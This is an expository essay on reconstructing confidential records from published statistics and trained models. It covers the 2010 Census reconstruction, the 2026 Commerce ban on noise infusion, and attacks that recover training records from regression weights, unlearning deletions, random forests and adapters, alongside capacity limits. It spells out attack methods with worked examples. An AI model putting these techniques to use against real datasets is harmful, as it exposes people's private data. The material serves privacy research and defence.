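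Abowd and colleagues used race as an example, though most people would not regard their race as a secret from someone who knows where they live. They note that the same method could apply to other census answers, such as whether a child is adopted or whether a home has more occupants than the lease allows. They explain which tables an attacker would add to recover each person's relationship to the head of the household, but they did not carry out that attack.

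### The dispute over chance

In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* (2022), Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the bureau's matches were no better than guessing. For example, someone who invented a Black woman aged 55 to 59 and placed her on the Alabama block would find a match, because two such women live there. On a block with hundreds of residents, many invented people would match a resident by chance.

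Abowd and colleagues reply that the critics' matching rule inflates the role of chance. In the bureau's test, each real record can match only one reconstructed record. Ten invented Black women aged 55 to 59 would produce two matches on the Alabama block under this rule, but all ten would match if the same real woman could count repeatedly. For the 97 million people in fully determined blocks, chance plays no part because the tables allow only one possible reconstruction. The critics are right that a raw match rate proves little, and the simple guessers measure what chance and neighbourhood statistics achieve alone. Those guessers do well for people in their block's majority, and the reconstruction adds little for them.

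Paul Francis argued in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) that an attacker can often infer a person's race correctly by guessing the majority race of their block, even from tables that the 2020 noise system protects. If every accurate inference were a breach, the new system would fail too. But guessing the majority race is not a breach under Abowd and colleagues' definition, because it would work equally well on someone who had not responded. It also can't explain the result for the 3.4 million people, because the majority guess is wrong for all of them.

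Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer stressed that many different files can fit the same tables, so finding one shows nothing about the real data. Measuring solution variability answers this objection directly, and Abowd and colleagues say they began doing so in early 2019 because of similar concerns. The objection fails for the 70 percent of blocks with a single solution. It has some force for the other blocks, though the 20.1 percent bound limits it. The critics' 2023 article, *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, also correctly distinguishes reconstruction from reidentification. A perfect reconstruction identifies nobody until the attacker finds a file with names, and the commercial data available in 2010 were poor.

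An attacker can also pick out records that are likely to be real when the published tables allow several solutions. Travis Dick, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues describe such an attack in *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2023). They run a randomised search many times for a file that fits the tables, then rank each candidate record by how often it appears. A record that appears in nearly every run is probably real, because it is unlikely to be an accident of one search. In tests on census data, the top-ranked records were much more likely to be real than the guesses of an attacker who knew only the general make-up of the population. This ranking is weaker than a certificate, because a record can appear in every run and still be false.

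### Noise in the 2020 Census

When the bureau decided in 2018 to protect the next census with differential privacy, it had only the reconstruction results. The evidence on re-identification came later.

The bureau built the TopDown Algorithm, which starts from counts for the nation, states, counties, tracts and blocks. It adds a random whole number, positive or negative, to each count. The noisy counts are inconsistent with each other, and some fall below zero, so the algorithm then builds a file of records whose counts match them as closely as possible. It begins with records for the nation and divides them among smaller and smaller areas. The bureau computes the published tables from this file. It kept each state's total population exact.

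An attacker can still turn these tables into equations and solve them. Even if the solution is unique, it is the noisy file, which the bureau could publish without further protection. The same noise protected both tables and microdata in 2020, whereas in 2010 the bureau had applied strict rules to microdata and weaker ones to tables.

Abowd and colleagues tested the system by running it on the 2010 data and repeating their attack. The attack found far fewer matches, and its accuracy was limited for people who differ from their neighbours. This test is important because the formal guarantee is weak at the large $\varepsilon$ the bureau chose. However, the test covers only the attack they ran, and they acknowledge that other attacks may succeed.

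Abowd and colleagues also tested the older methods. Swapping households at a low rate kept the tables about as accurate as in 2010, but a high rate made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did. They concluded that even enhanced swapping would not have stopped the attack.

The other option was suppression, or leaving numbers out. The bureau had used it in 1980, and the same rules would have blanked up to 83.8 percent of the cells in the four main tables for drawing voting districts. Even that would not have guaranteed protection. If a table shows a total of 16 and hides one of its two parts, a reader can subtract the visible part, 12, to find the missing 4. To prevent this, an agency has to hide additional, harmless cells, which the 1980 rules did not require the bureau to do. Suppression on this scale would also have made the tables useless for their main legal purpose,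 because states combine blocks into new districts of nearly equal population and can't do that if the numbers for many blocks are missing.

### The 2026 order against noise

The Department of Commerce has since banned noise as a protection for new statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. Its order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), which took effect on 4 June, states that "Noise infusion shall not be used for any statistical product." The agencies must prefer coarsening, which means publishing less detail, for example by rounding numbers or merging groups. They may suppress numbers only as a last resort, when the law rules out coarsening or when coarsening would largely ruin the product's accuracy or usefulness.

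The ban covers more than differential privacy. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), noise infusion includes household swapping and synthetic data, so the bureau can't return to its 2010 methods either. The ban doesn't affect tables already published, including those from the 2020 Census. The bureau may also keep using internal files that already contain noise if it adds no more.

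The case for the order rests on accuracy. The department makes accurate and objective information its primary objective, and the Census Bureau writes that noise had led to concerns that its statistics were less accurate and less trustworthy. A coarse, unrounded table can give a town the true number of residents aged 30 to 39, such as 212, whereas each figure in a more detailed table with noise may be off by a few people. The Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce’s Order on Disclosure Avoidance* acknowledges that how much confidentiality to trade for accuracy is a legitimate policy question, but warns that a policy can require more than any method can deliver.

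Opponents reply that giving up noise would not necessarily mean getting exact numbers. Brookings' *What’s the noise?* reports that many experts expect the agencies to merge or withhold more data instead, to meet their legal duty of confidentiality. The Association of Public Data Users' briefing *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026) argues that modern methods are often more accurate than rounding. It predicts that rural areas will lose the most. In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 people, and the briefing warns that even county-level figures may be hard to publish there. School planners, who need the number of children of each age, might get only five- or ten-year age groups.

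Critics also point to what noise had made possible. The Tax Policy Center's *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis* says the 2020 system measured the worst-case risk of disclosure, which let the bureau release more detailed tables and report openly how the protection affected them. The privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines, in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, argues that banning noise does not remove the underlying trade-off.

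The 2010 reconstruction supports the critics on this last point. Abowd and colleagues successfully attacked tables that were already coarse by the order's definition, since the tables grouped most adults into age bands. These tables also came from a swapped file. If the bureau published the same tables from an unswapped file, the same integer program would return people's actual answers, and the certificate would apply to real residents.

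Rounding is also more like noise than the order implies. Rounding a count to the nearest 5 changes it by at most 2, which hides a good deal on a block of 16 people but is a small error over a tract of several thousand. The Dinur-Nissim theorem applies equally to errors from rounding and errors from a random number generator. Coarsening can protect people, but only if the Census Bureau publishes far fewer numbers about small areas than it did in 2010. The bureau says the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of what it publishes, especially for small areas and small groups.

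It is still unclear how much detail will disappear. The order's text has no timetable or list of products. North Carolina's state budget office wrote in September that the order gave no details on implementation and left most decisions open, including which products it covers (NC OSBM, 2026).

At a statisticians' conference in Boston in August, Census Bureau leaders said they were not discontinuing any data products, according to the Data Foundation's *Understanding DAO 216-26*. But Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* reports that officials also conceded that the ban would make it impossible to publish some data.

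The Bureau of Economic Analysis began applying the order within days, in its 10 June release on foreign investment in the United States, according to APDU. The order also led the Census Bureau to postpone the 2025 results of the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey of households. The bureau announced the delay on 4 August without setting a new date. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, blamed the order and asked the Secretary of Commerce to resolve the problem. The bureau then scheduled the results for 29 October (Census Bureau, *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates*, 2026). These results will offer little evidence of how small places will fare, because the main estimates cover only areas with at least 65,000 people and the supplementary ones only areas with at least 20,000 (Census Bureau announcement, 2026).

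The bureau expects to finish moving the survey to the permitted methods by 2029. It plans to publish a demonstration product for the 2030 Census in mid-2027 and ask for comments. Data users can then see how much detail about small areas the bureau intends to remove, and outside researchers can run the reconstruction on whatever tables the product includes.

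## The view that exact weights are exact answers about the records

A census table is plainly a list of sums over people. The view that exact weights determine the training data rests on the claim that a fitted model is also a list of sums, although nobody labels them that way. The sums appear at the end of training. At the minimum of the loss, no small change in any weight can lower the loss further, so the gradient is zero. The gradient of the total loss is the sum of the gradients for the individual records, which gives

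$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta; z_i) = 0$$

where $z_i$ is record $i$ and $\ell$ is the loss on that record. This is one equation for each weight. Anyone who has the weights can substitute them for $\theta$, and then the records are the only unknowns. A model with billions of weights would provide billions of equations, about as many as the census attack used.

### A regression on four people

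Suppose a clinic keeps a secret bit for each of four patients, 1 if the patient has a certain condition and 0 if not. An attacker knows that the patients visited $x$ = 1, 2, 4 and 8 times. Their bits, in the same order, are $y$ = 1, 1, 0 and 1. The clinic publishes the line $a + bx$ that predicts the bits with the smallest squared error, where $a = 0.7826$ and $b = -0.0087$. The line is almost flat, and a reader would learn little from it except that most of the patients have the condition.

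At the minimum, the two weights satisfy two equations:

$$4a + 15b = \sum_i y_i, \qquad 15a + 85b = \sum_i x_i y_i$$

Here 4 is the number of patients, 15 is the sum of their visits and 85 is the sum of the squares. The attacker can therefore compute both left-hand sides, which are 3.00 and 11.00. This means that three patients have the condition and made 11 visits between them. The only way to get 11 from 1, 2, 4 and 8 is 1 + 2 + 8, so the attacker knows whether each patient has the condition.

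Rounding the weights to two decimals doesn't help the clinic. With 0.78 and −0.01, the sums are 2.97 and 10.85, which still round to 3 and 11. With one decimal, the weights are 0.8 and 0.0, and the second sum becomes 12. That is 4 + 8, which gets three of the four bits wrong. The error grows because the attacker multiplies the weights by numbers as large as 85. However, a more patient attacker could fit a line to each of the 16 possible lists of bits and round the results. Only the true list gives 0.8 and 0.0, so even weights rounded to one decimal are enough to recover the bits.

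The example works because every group of patients has a different total number of visits. If the visits were 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the two sums were 2 and 5, the attacker could not tell whether the patients with the condition were the first and fourth or the second and third. Doubling the number of visits from each patient to the next would keep all the totals distinct, but the thirtieth patient would then have to make more than 500 million visits. With realistic features and a larger group, an attacker needs more than two equations.

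### Many regressions on the same people

Kasiviswanathan, Rudelson and Smith (2012), in *The Power of Linear Reconstruction Attacks*, worked out how many fitted models are enough for reconstruction. Their database has one secret bit for each of $n$ people and $d$ other columns, such as age or postal code, all of which the attacker knows. For each column, the publisher fits a regression with a single weight to predict the secret bit from that column alone. If there are at least twice as many columns as people, and the error in each published weight is well below $1/\sqrt{n}$, the attacker recovers all but a vanishing share of the bits.

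For 10,000 people, this means at least 20,000 regressions on the same people, 20,000 public columns and errors well below 0.01. This error limit is the Dinur-Nissim limit in different units. Each weight is a sum over the people divided by a number of up to $n$, so an error of $\sqrt{n} = 100$ in the sum becomes 0.01 in the weight. The proof also assumes that column entries are random and independent. Real columns are correlated, as age and years of schooling are among children, so they may provide less information.

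One might expect logistic regression to resist this attack, because it passes a weighted sum of the features through an S-shaped curve to get a probability $p_i$. But at the minimum its weights satisfy

$$\sum_i x_i y_i = \sum_i x_i p_i$$

and the attacker can compute every $p_i$ from the weights and the public features. The curve affects only the side of the equation that the attacker already knows. The same numbers of columns and people are enough.

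Kasiviswanathan and colleagues extend the attack to many other loss functions by using the fact that a bit has only two possible values. Any term $g_i(s_i)$ that depends on person $i$'s secret bit $s_i$ must equal either $g_i(0)$ or $g_i(1)$, so the attacker can rewrite it as

$$g_i(s_i) = g_i(0) + s_i\,\big(g_i(1) - g_i(0)\big)$$

This turns any equation that is a sum over people into a linear equation in the secret bits, however complicated the loss is. The theorem requires a differentiable loss that meets a mild condition on its variance. The more sharply the gradient can change with the weights, the smaller the errors have to be.

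The same reasoning covers a classifier's error rate. Suppose a publisher reports how many people a decision tree misclassifies. These are the people whose bit is 1 when the tree predicts 0, or 0 when it predicts 1. An attacker who knows the tree and the public columns knows the prediction for each person, so the number of mistakes is a linear query. These attacks need far fewer columns when the publisher reports the statistic for every combination of columns. If it is reported for every pair, about 100 columns could be enough for 10,000 people, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

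These theorems are good evidence that complicated fitting does not by itself hide the records. However, the attacks in them recover one bit per person when everything else about the person is public. Developers who release an image classifier or a language model usually keep the inputs secret, and they release a few models rather than 20,000.

A single model with many weights does provide many equations. A linear regression with as many independent columns as people fits every bit exactly, so an attacker who has the columns can recover each person's bit by running the model, without solving any equations. The same is true of a neural network that fits all its training labels. But if the network was trained on photographs, the attacker must already have them and learns only their labels.

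### One missing record

An informed adversary, who has every record except one, can also solve the equations for the missing inputs. The proof by Balle and colleagues covers generalised linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression. In these models, the gradient for a record is its list of features $x$ multiplied by the prediction error $p - y$. Moving everything the attacker knows to one side gives

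$$x\,(p - y) = -\sum_{\text{known } i} x_i\,(p_i - y_i) - \lambda\theta$$

The term $\lambda\theta$ comes from the penalty on large weights that developers often add to the loss, and it is zero if there is no penalty. The right-hand side, $r$, is a list of numbers that the attacker can compute. It equals the missing features $x$ times one unknown number, $p - y$. If the model has an intercept, the first feature of every record is 1, so the first entry of $r$ is $p - y$. The attacker divides $r$ by that entry to get $x$, runs the model on $x$ to get $p$, and subtracts the first entry of $r$ from $p$ to get $y$.

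Suppose the attacker has the first three patients' records and the clinic's two weights. The prediction errors for the known patients are −0.2261, −0.2348 and 0.7478, which add up to 0.2869. When each error is multiplied by that patient's number of visits, the sum is 2.2955. The missing patient's entries in $r$ are therefore −0.2869 and −2.2955, and their ratio is 8.00, the correct number of visits. The line predicts 0.713 for 8 visits, and 0.713 + 0.287 = 1.00, the correct bit.

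Balle and colleagues point out that the attack works equally well whether the model overfits or generalises. It fails only if the model predicts the missing record perfectly, because then $r$ is zero. The attack also requires that only one record be missing. A model with $d$ weights gives $d$ equations, and each missing record has $d$ unknowns, counting its label, so two missing records give twice as many unknowns as equations.

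Neural networks have no such formula, so the researchers used a second network. To train it, the attacker adds one image from a separate pool to the known records, trains a model on the result, and repeats this with thousands of different images. The second network learns to predict the added image from each model's weights, and the attacker applies it to the released model. Balle and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 handwritten digits and 1,000 small colour photographs. The attacker knew 10,000 other digits or 5,000 other photographs. The table shows the average squared error per pixel.

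| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Closest image the attacker already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attacker sees only the model's outputs | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Model uses ReLU, a very common activation function | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Attacker doesn't know the starting weights | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

A reconstruction with a smaller error than the one in the first row is closer to the target than anything the attacker already had, so it must contain information from the released model. The standard attack's error is well below that level. It stayed there when the attacker knew 50,000 other photographs instead of 5,000, so the larger training set did not hide the missing image.

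But the attack fails when the attacker doesn't know the random starting weights. For the digits, the researchers trained the second network on 5 million models, using 500 different starts for each of 10,000 images, and the error did not improve. They suspect that reconstruction may be impossible in this case. Developers can keep the starting weights secret if they train from scratch, but not if they fine-tune a public model, though the reconstructions were also less accurate when the attacker first saw a model that was already close to fully trained.

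### Two models that differ by one person

The requirement to know all the other records disappears if the developer releases the model twice, once with a person's record and once without it. This can happen when someone asks a developer to delete their data and the developer retrains the model, a practice known as machine unlearning. Bertran, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning*, showed that the deletion can expose the very record it was meant to protect. For linear regression, the weights before and after, $\theta^+$ and $\theta^-$, satisfy

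$$C\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-) = \alpha\, x$$

where $x$ is the deleted person's list of features, $\alpha$ is an unknown number, and $C$ is a table of sums over everyone's features. Again the intercept gives the scale.

If the clinic deletes its fourth patient and fits the line again, the weights change from 0.7826 and −0.0087 to 1.5 and −0.3571. The differences are −0.7174 and 0.3484. The entries of $C$ are the 4, 15 and 85 from the earlier equations, so the attacker computes

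$$4(-0.7174) + 15(0.3484) = 2.356, \qquad 15(-0.7174) + 85(0.3484) = 18.853$$

The ratio is 8.00, the deleted patient's number of visits. This time the attacker used only totals, not individual records. Averages would work as well as totals because the division cancels the overall scale, and an attacker can estimate averages from a public sample of similar people.

Bertran and colleagues tried this on incomes from the 2018 American Community Survey in New York, California and Texas. They split each state's data into a private half for training and a public half for the attacker, then deleted one person at a time and fully retrained the model after each deletion. The attack recovered the deleted person's features almost perfectly, even though the models explained only about 30 percent of the variation in income. A leading membership inference attack on a single model of this kind did little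 better than guessing, so nearly all the danger came from having the models from both before and after the deletion.

For logistic regression and other losses, the equation holds only approximately, and the reconstructions were less exact, though many were still close. The attack also produced recognisable images from classifiers with about 40,000 trained weights on top of a fixed layer. Deleting a record can expose it in other models too. *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning* (2022) examines classifiers that give each new input the label of the most similar training record. It reports that an attacker can completely recover a deleted input by querying such a classifier before and after the deletion, without seeing its parameters.

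For neural networks, *UnlearnShield* (2026) describes an attack on approximate unlearning, in which the developer adjusts the weights instead of retraining. The attacker searches for an input whose simulated deletion moves the weights in the same direction as the real deletion did. This works because the change in the weights carries information about the deleted record's gradient.

Researchers can create the same risk without a deletion request by publishing two studies of overlapping groups. In *Reconstructing Genotypes in Private Genomic Databases from Genetic Risk Scores*, Paige, Bell and colleagues (2021) studied regressions that predict a trait from genetic variants. Geneticists routinely publish the weights of these models because they are the main finding. Using a database of dogs, the researchers fitted a model to predict the average body weight of each dog's breed from 200 variants,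 then added one dog and fitted the model again. Comparing the two sets of model weights revealed the added dog's variants with 100 percent accuracy.

They also recovered three added dogs at once. For each variant, the comparison yields the sum of fixed amounts, one for each added dog that carries the variant. Each unknown is either 0 or 1, as in the Dinur-Nissim theorem, so three dogs give at most eight possible sums, and the attacker can work out from these which dogs carry which variants.

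The perfect results required knowing how often each variant, and each pair of variants, occurred in the private database. When Paige and colleagues estimated these rates from other dogs, the attack made mistakes but still did much better than always guessing the most common variant. The estimates improved as the public sample grew.

A survey of optimisation methods in machine learning, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), also warns that releasing several models trained on the same data increases the privacy risk. Each additional model adds equations about the same records, as additional tables did in the census attack. But these deletion attacks target one person or a handful. Successive versions of a commercial model typically differ by far more records than that, and a change in weights caused by thousands of records is harder to separate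 into individual ones.

### Models that store counts

An attacker can invert some models without knowing any records or having a second model. A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote on the answer, and each tree sorts records by yes-or-no questions about their features. The scikit-learn library stores how many training records of each class reached each point in each tree, so anyone who releases such a forest also publishes tables of these counts.

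Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset*, attacked these counts much as the census team attacked the published tables. An attacker might learn from one tree that both records in class 0 have a 0 for the second and third features, and from another that one of the two records in class 1 has a 1 for the second feature and the other has a 0. The attacker doesn't know which record in one tree matches which record in the next, so the hard part is finding a single dataset that fits all the trees. To find one, Ferry and colleagues used a constraint programming solver, which searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions. The attacker needed only the forest and the possible values of each feature.

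When every tree used every record, the solver recovered the dataset almost perfectly, even from a small number of trees. By default, many programs instead train each tree on a random draw from the records, in which some records appear several times and others not at all, and this makes the counts harder to reconcile. The researchers gave the solver the probability of each number of repetitions and had it search for the most probable dataset, and it still recovered most of the data. They also proved that the problem is NP-hard, so it can be impractically slow to solve in the worst case, but as with the census, this did not protect the data in practice.

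Adding noise to the counts helps protect the records but makes predictions less accurate. In *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025) found that the only forests that fully resisted their attack predicted no better than a model that always gives the same answer.

Random forests are the strongest evidence for the view, because the attack reconstructs whole records from one released model. They are also unusually easy to attack, since each stored number is a count and its place in the tree shows exactly which records it includes.

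### Unknown inputs and unfinished training

When the inputs are secret and the model stores no counts, even exact weights can fit more than one dataset. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) gives a simple example in which a line fitted to the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) is $y = x$, and so is a line fitted to (1, 1) and (2, 2). The equations are also no longer linear, because each unknown input is multiplied by a prediction error that depends on that input. Dinur and Nissim's methods for sums of secret bits do not apply to such equations.

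The other difficulty is that the equations hold only at the minimum of the loss. If training stops earlier, the gradients add up to a leftover amount that the attacker doesn't know. Suppose the clinic's software stops at weights of exactly 0.8 and 0. However many decimals the clinic published, an attacker who assumed that training had finished would compute a total of 12 visits instead of 11. Trying all 16 lists of bits would not help, because none of them has its minimum at those weights. An informed adversary would conclude that the fourth patient made 6.5 visits instead of 8.

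A single record can be recovered only if the leftover is small compared with that record's gradient, no matter how many records there are. Software for linear and logistic regression usually gets close enough to the minimum. Language model training usually doesn't, because developers commonly make only one pass through the data and stop while further training on the same records would still lower the loss. So although a language model's weights are the exact result of a training run, they usually don't exactly solve the equations this view depends on.

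An attacker who knew the developer's whole procedure could do without those equations by training a model on each candidate dataset and comparing its weights with the released ones. The neural network attack by Balle and colleagues approximates this when only one image is unknown, and even then it needs thousands of training runs and the correct starting weights. If the whole dataset is unknown, the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of records, and the attacker has no linear program to narrow them down.

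## The view that weights hold too little to be turned back into records

A large language model's weights take up far less space than its training data, so many different datasets must produce the same weights. This is the main reason to think that nobody can turn weights back into records. Even if an attacker could train a model on every possible dataset and keep the ones that produce the released weights, a vast number of datasets would remain, with no way to tell which one the developer used. People who hold this view also argue that training discards whatever the model doesn't use, and that developers rarely publish what an attacker would need to know about the training run.

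### Counting bits

Suppose a publisher computes a 10-bit file from 20 secret bits. There are 1,024 possible files and 1,048,576 possible databases. An attacker who makes one guess for each file can name at most 1,024 databases. If all the databases are equally likely, the guess is right at most once in 1,024 times. In general, for a file of $b$ bits and a database of $k$ secret bits,

$$\Pr[\text{the whole reconstruction is correct}] \le \frac{2^b}{2^k}$$

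This limit holds for every training algorithm and every attacker, however much computing power they have. It did not prevent the census reconstruction, because the tables contained slightly more than one statistic for every unknown bit.

Text is partly predictable, so $k$ should count only the bits that someone who knows the language can't guess. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia, and its predictions left about 4 bits of uncertainty per token in text it had not seen. Better models leave less, but still a few bits per token.

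### How many bits a weight can hold

The size of the file limits how much information the weights can hold. A weight stored as a 16-bit number can hold at most 16 bits. Morris and colleagues measured how much of that space training uses. They trained models on random strings, which leave nothing general to learn, because with ordinary text it is hard to separate what a model has memorised from what it has learned about language in general.

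Each string had 64 tokens, drawn at random from a list of 2,048. Choosing one token out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a string contains 704. After training, the researchers calculated how many bits it would take to encode each string with the help of the model's predictions. If the model gives string $x$ the probability $p(x)$, the encoding takes $-\log_2 p(x)$ bits, and the memorised amount is the saving:

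$$m(x) = 704 + \log_2 p(x)$$

For example, a model that gives each correct token a probability of one half needs 64 bits to encode the string, so it has stored the other 640 bits.

The researchers added up the savings over all the strings and repeated the experiment with larger and larger datasets. The total rose and then levelled off, at about 25 million bits for a model with 6.86 million parameters, enough for some 36,000 complete strings. The models averaged 3.51 bits per parameter with 16-bit weights and 3.83 with 32-bit weights, so doubling the size of the file added only 9 percent to the capacity. Morris and colleagues call their figures lower bounds, because training may not produce the weights that store the most.

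Other estimates vary with the task and the length of training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, with the lower figure taken from a study by Allen-Zhu and Li that used invented facts. Tan and colleagues repeated the random-string test by fine-tuning all the weights of a small pretrained model, and measured 3.04 bits per parameter after 16,000 training steps and 3.95 after 256,000. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) reports about 0.785 bits per parameter in two-layer models trained to memorise a single random label for each short input.

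Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (October 2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that earlier researchers underestimated capacity because they trained too briefly and tuned their settings too little. The team trained one-layer models on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", showing them each fact up to 40,000 times. They looked for the narrowest model that could recall every fact, where width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the necessary width grew only as the logarithm of the number of facts, so the number of facts a model could memorise grew exponentially with its width.

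This result doesn't remove the ceiling. The model also has an embedding table, which holds one list of numbers for every entity and relation. In these experiments, the table grew with the number of facts. Nobody can compress random facts, so the file must have enough bits for all of them, in the embedding table or elsewhere. The study gives good reason to doubt that 3.6 is a universal constant, but whatever the right figure is, a model can't store more bits than its file contains.

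There is also little evidence that newer training methods store more facts per parameter. Li tested open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters on 1,400 factual questions, many of them obscure. Larger models answered more of them correctly, but among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones did not do detectably better than older ones of the same size.

### Which models have room for their data

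Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens. The table compares it with a 355-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 10,000 texts of 64 tokens each.

| | Llama 3 8B | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | 29 billion bits | 1.3 billion bits |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 640,000 |
| Capacity per token | 0.002 bits | 2,000 bits |

At 4 bits per token, Llama 3's training data contains 60 trillion bits, about 2,000 times what the model can hold. Repeated text lowers that total, but it would have to do so about two-thousandfold for the data to fit. Even if all 16 bits of every weight stored training data, the model would hold less than 0.01 bits per token, so nobody will ever recover the whole training set from these weights alone.

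The fine-tuned model, by contrast, has roughly 500 times the room it needs to store its 640,000 tokens, which contain about 2.6 million bits. Its earlier training doesn't use up this room, since the pretrained model that Tan and colleagues fine-tuned could still store nearly 4 bits of new data per parameter. This count doesn't show that an attacker can read the texts out of the weights, but the developer can't rely on limited capacity to protect them.

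The counting argument applies only above about one token of training data per parameter, because a parameter holds about as many bits as a token contains. Hayes and colleagues trained their language models on 20 tokens per parameter, so the models had room for less than a twentieth of their data. The image classifier of Iurada and colleagues had more parameters per photograph than each photograph has bits (roughly 25,000). The argument therefore covers large language models trained from scratch on far more text than they can hold, but not most fine-tuning on small datasets, or image classifiers with very many parameters per image.

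A model's limited capacity also makes it harder to tell training texts from unseen ones, a task called membership inference. Morris and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 19 million, 77 million and 171 million texts, then tested for membership by how well each model predicted a text. The test scored 0.96, 0.71 and 0.55 respectively, where guessing scores 0.5. They predict that this simple test does no better than guessing on the average text for models trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, as current ones are.

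### What a small adapter can hold

Developers who fine-tune a public model often release only an adapter, a small file of extra weights that works together with the base model. A common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each large matrix of weights $W$ in the base model unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W + \frac{a}{r}BA$$

Here $a$ is a fixed scale, and the rank $r$ is the number of columns in $B$ and of rows in $A$. Full fine-tuning of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns adjusts 16.8 million weights, while a rank-16 adapter has only about 131,000.

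Tan and colleagues measured between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per adapter weight on a small base model. Adapters of higher rank held more per weight. Adapters in the layers that process each token separately held 50% more than adapters of similar size in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

On a model with 7 billion parameters, a rank-16 adapter has about 40 million weights. At 2 bits each, it can hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes of incompressible data. That is enough for about 20 million tokens of ordinary text, or some 200 long novels. The researchers regard this as a lower bound because the amount stored was still rising when they stopped training. Someone who shares an adapter trained on clinical notes therefore can't rely on its small size to protect the patients.

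Ordinary fine-tuning may use very little of this capacity. When Tan and colleagues trained an adapter with 2.2 million weights to add three-digit numbers, it stored only about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples. They also planted random eight-digit identifiers of 26.4 bits each in the training data for another task. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of an identifier that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared 4 times and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times.

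How much the adapter stored also depended on the training method. The researchers repeated the experiment with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model's own correct answers instead of showing it the right ones. The adapter then stored none of the identifiers, because the model never guessed one.

### Many datasets, one model

Even a model with plenty of capacity may keep only part of its training data. Statisticians call a summary of the data sufficient for a model if fitting the model requires nothing else from the data. Two datasets with the same summary then produce the same model, so an attacker can't tell from the weights which one was used.

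*On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* applies this idea to reconstruction. It begins with Bayesian models, whose publishers release many plausible sets of weights instead of a single best one. The simplest example is estimating the mean of some numbers. The result depends only on their count and sum, so 1, 2 and 6 give the same result as 3, 3 and 3.

Another example is a model that predicts the test scores of 434 children from their mothers' IQs. The fitted model depends on six totals: the number of children, the sum of the IQs, the sum of the scores, the sums of their squares, and the sum of each IQ times the matching score. An attacker could learn the average score and how closely the scores follow the IQs. But the records contain 868 numbers, and six totals can't determine them.

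For a model with a single set of trained weights $\theta^*$, the paper analyses attacks that search for a dataset whose gradients add up to zero. Such an attack can't distinguish the real records $x_i$ from invented records $z_j$ if

$$\sum_i \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta^*; x_i) = \sum_j \nabla_\theta\, \ell(\theta^*; z_j)$$

An attacker can recover only the features of the records that affect the gradients. If a classifier first converts every photograph to greyscale, its weights give no direct information about the original colours, however many weights there are.

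This argument gets weaker as models get larger. The equation sets one condition for each weight, and a small dataset may be the only one that satisfies billions of these conditions. The paper concludes that models that use more features of the data expose more of it. An attacker who has the Bayesian version of a straight-line regression can learn the sum of the inputs and the sum of their squares. Adding a squared term to the model also reveals the sums of their third and fourth powers. Sufficient statistics can protect the children in a two-variable regression. Although researchers have proved that some networks' weights fit more than one dataset, sufficient statistics don't guarantee protection in a network with millions of weights.

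### Secret training runs

The census attackers could write down their equations because the bureau documents which people it counted in each number. Equally complete documentation for weights would include the developer's code and settings, the random starting weights and the order in which the program processed the records. Developers who release weights often keep much of this secret.

To test a candidate dataset by retraining the model, an attacker has to get all these details right. There are more than $10^{35{,}000}$ possible orders for 10,000 texts, and different orders usually lead to different weights. Not knowing the starting weights was enough to make the neural network attack by Balle and colleagues fail.

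But secrecy is a weaker protection than lack of space. A developer can leak or publish the details. Programs also usually generate their random choices from a single number, called the seed. An attacker who has the rest of the code may only need to guess the seed, which is far easier than guessing the order directly.

Attacks that rely on the gradients adding up to zero don't need these details. Keeping them secret matters most for models whose training stops before the loss reaches its minimum. Most large language models are in this group, and they already have too little capacity to hold their training data.

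### A regulator and a court

The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information takes this view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper on EU data protection law. The paper states that the training data "can never be fully reconstructed from the model" and concludes that language models store no personal data. On this interpretation, people can't demand that a company delete their data from a model's weights, but they can make claims about the model's inputs and outputs. The interpretation also allows a company to lawfully use a model that another company trained unlawfully.

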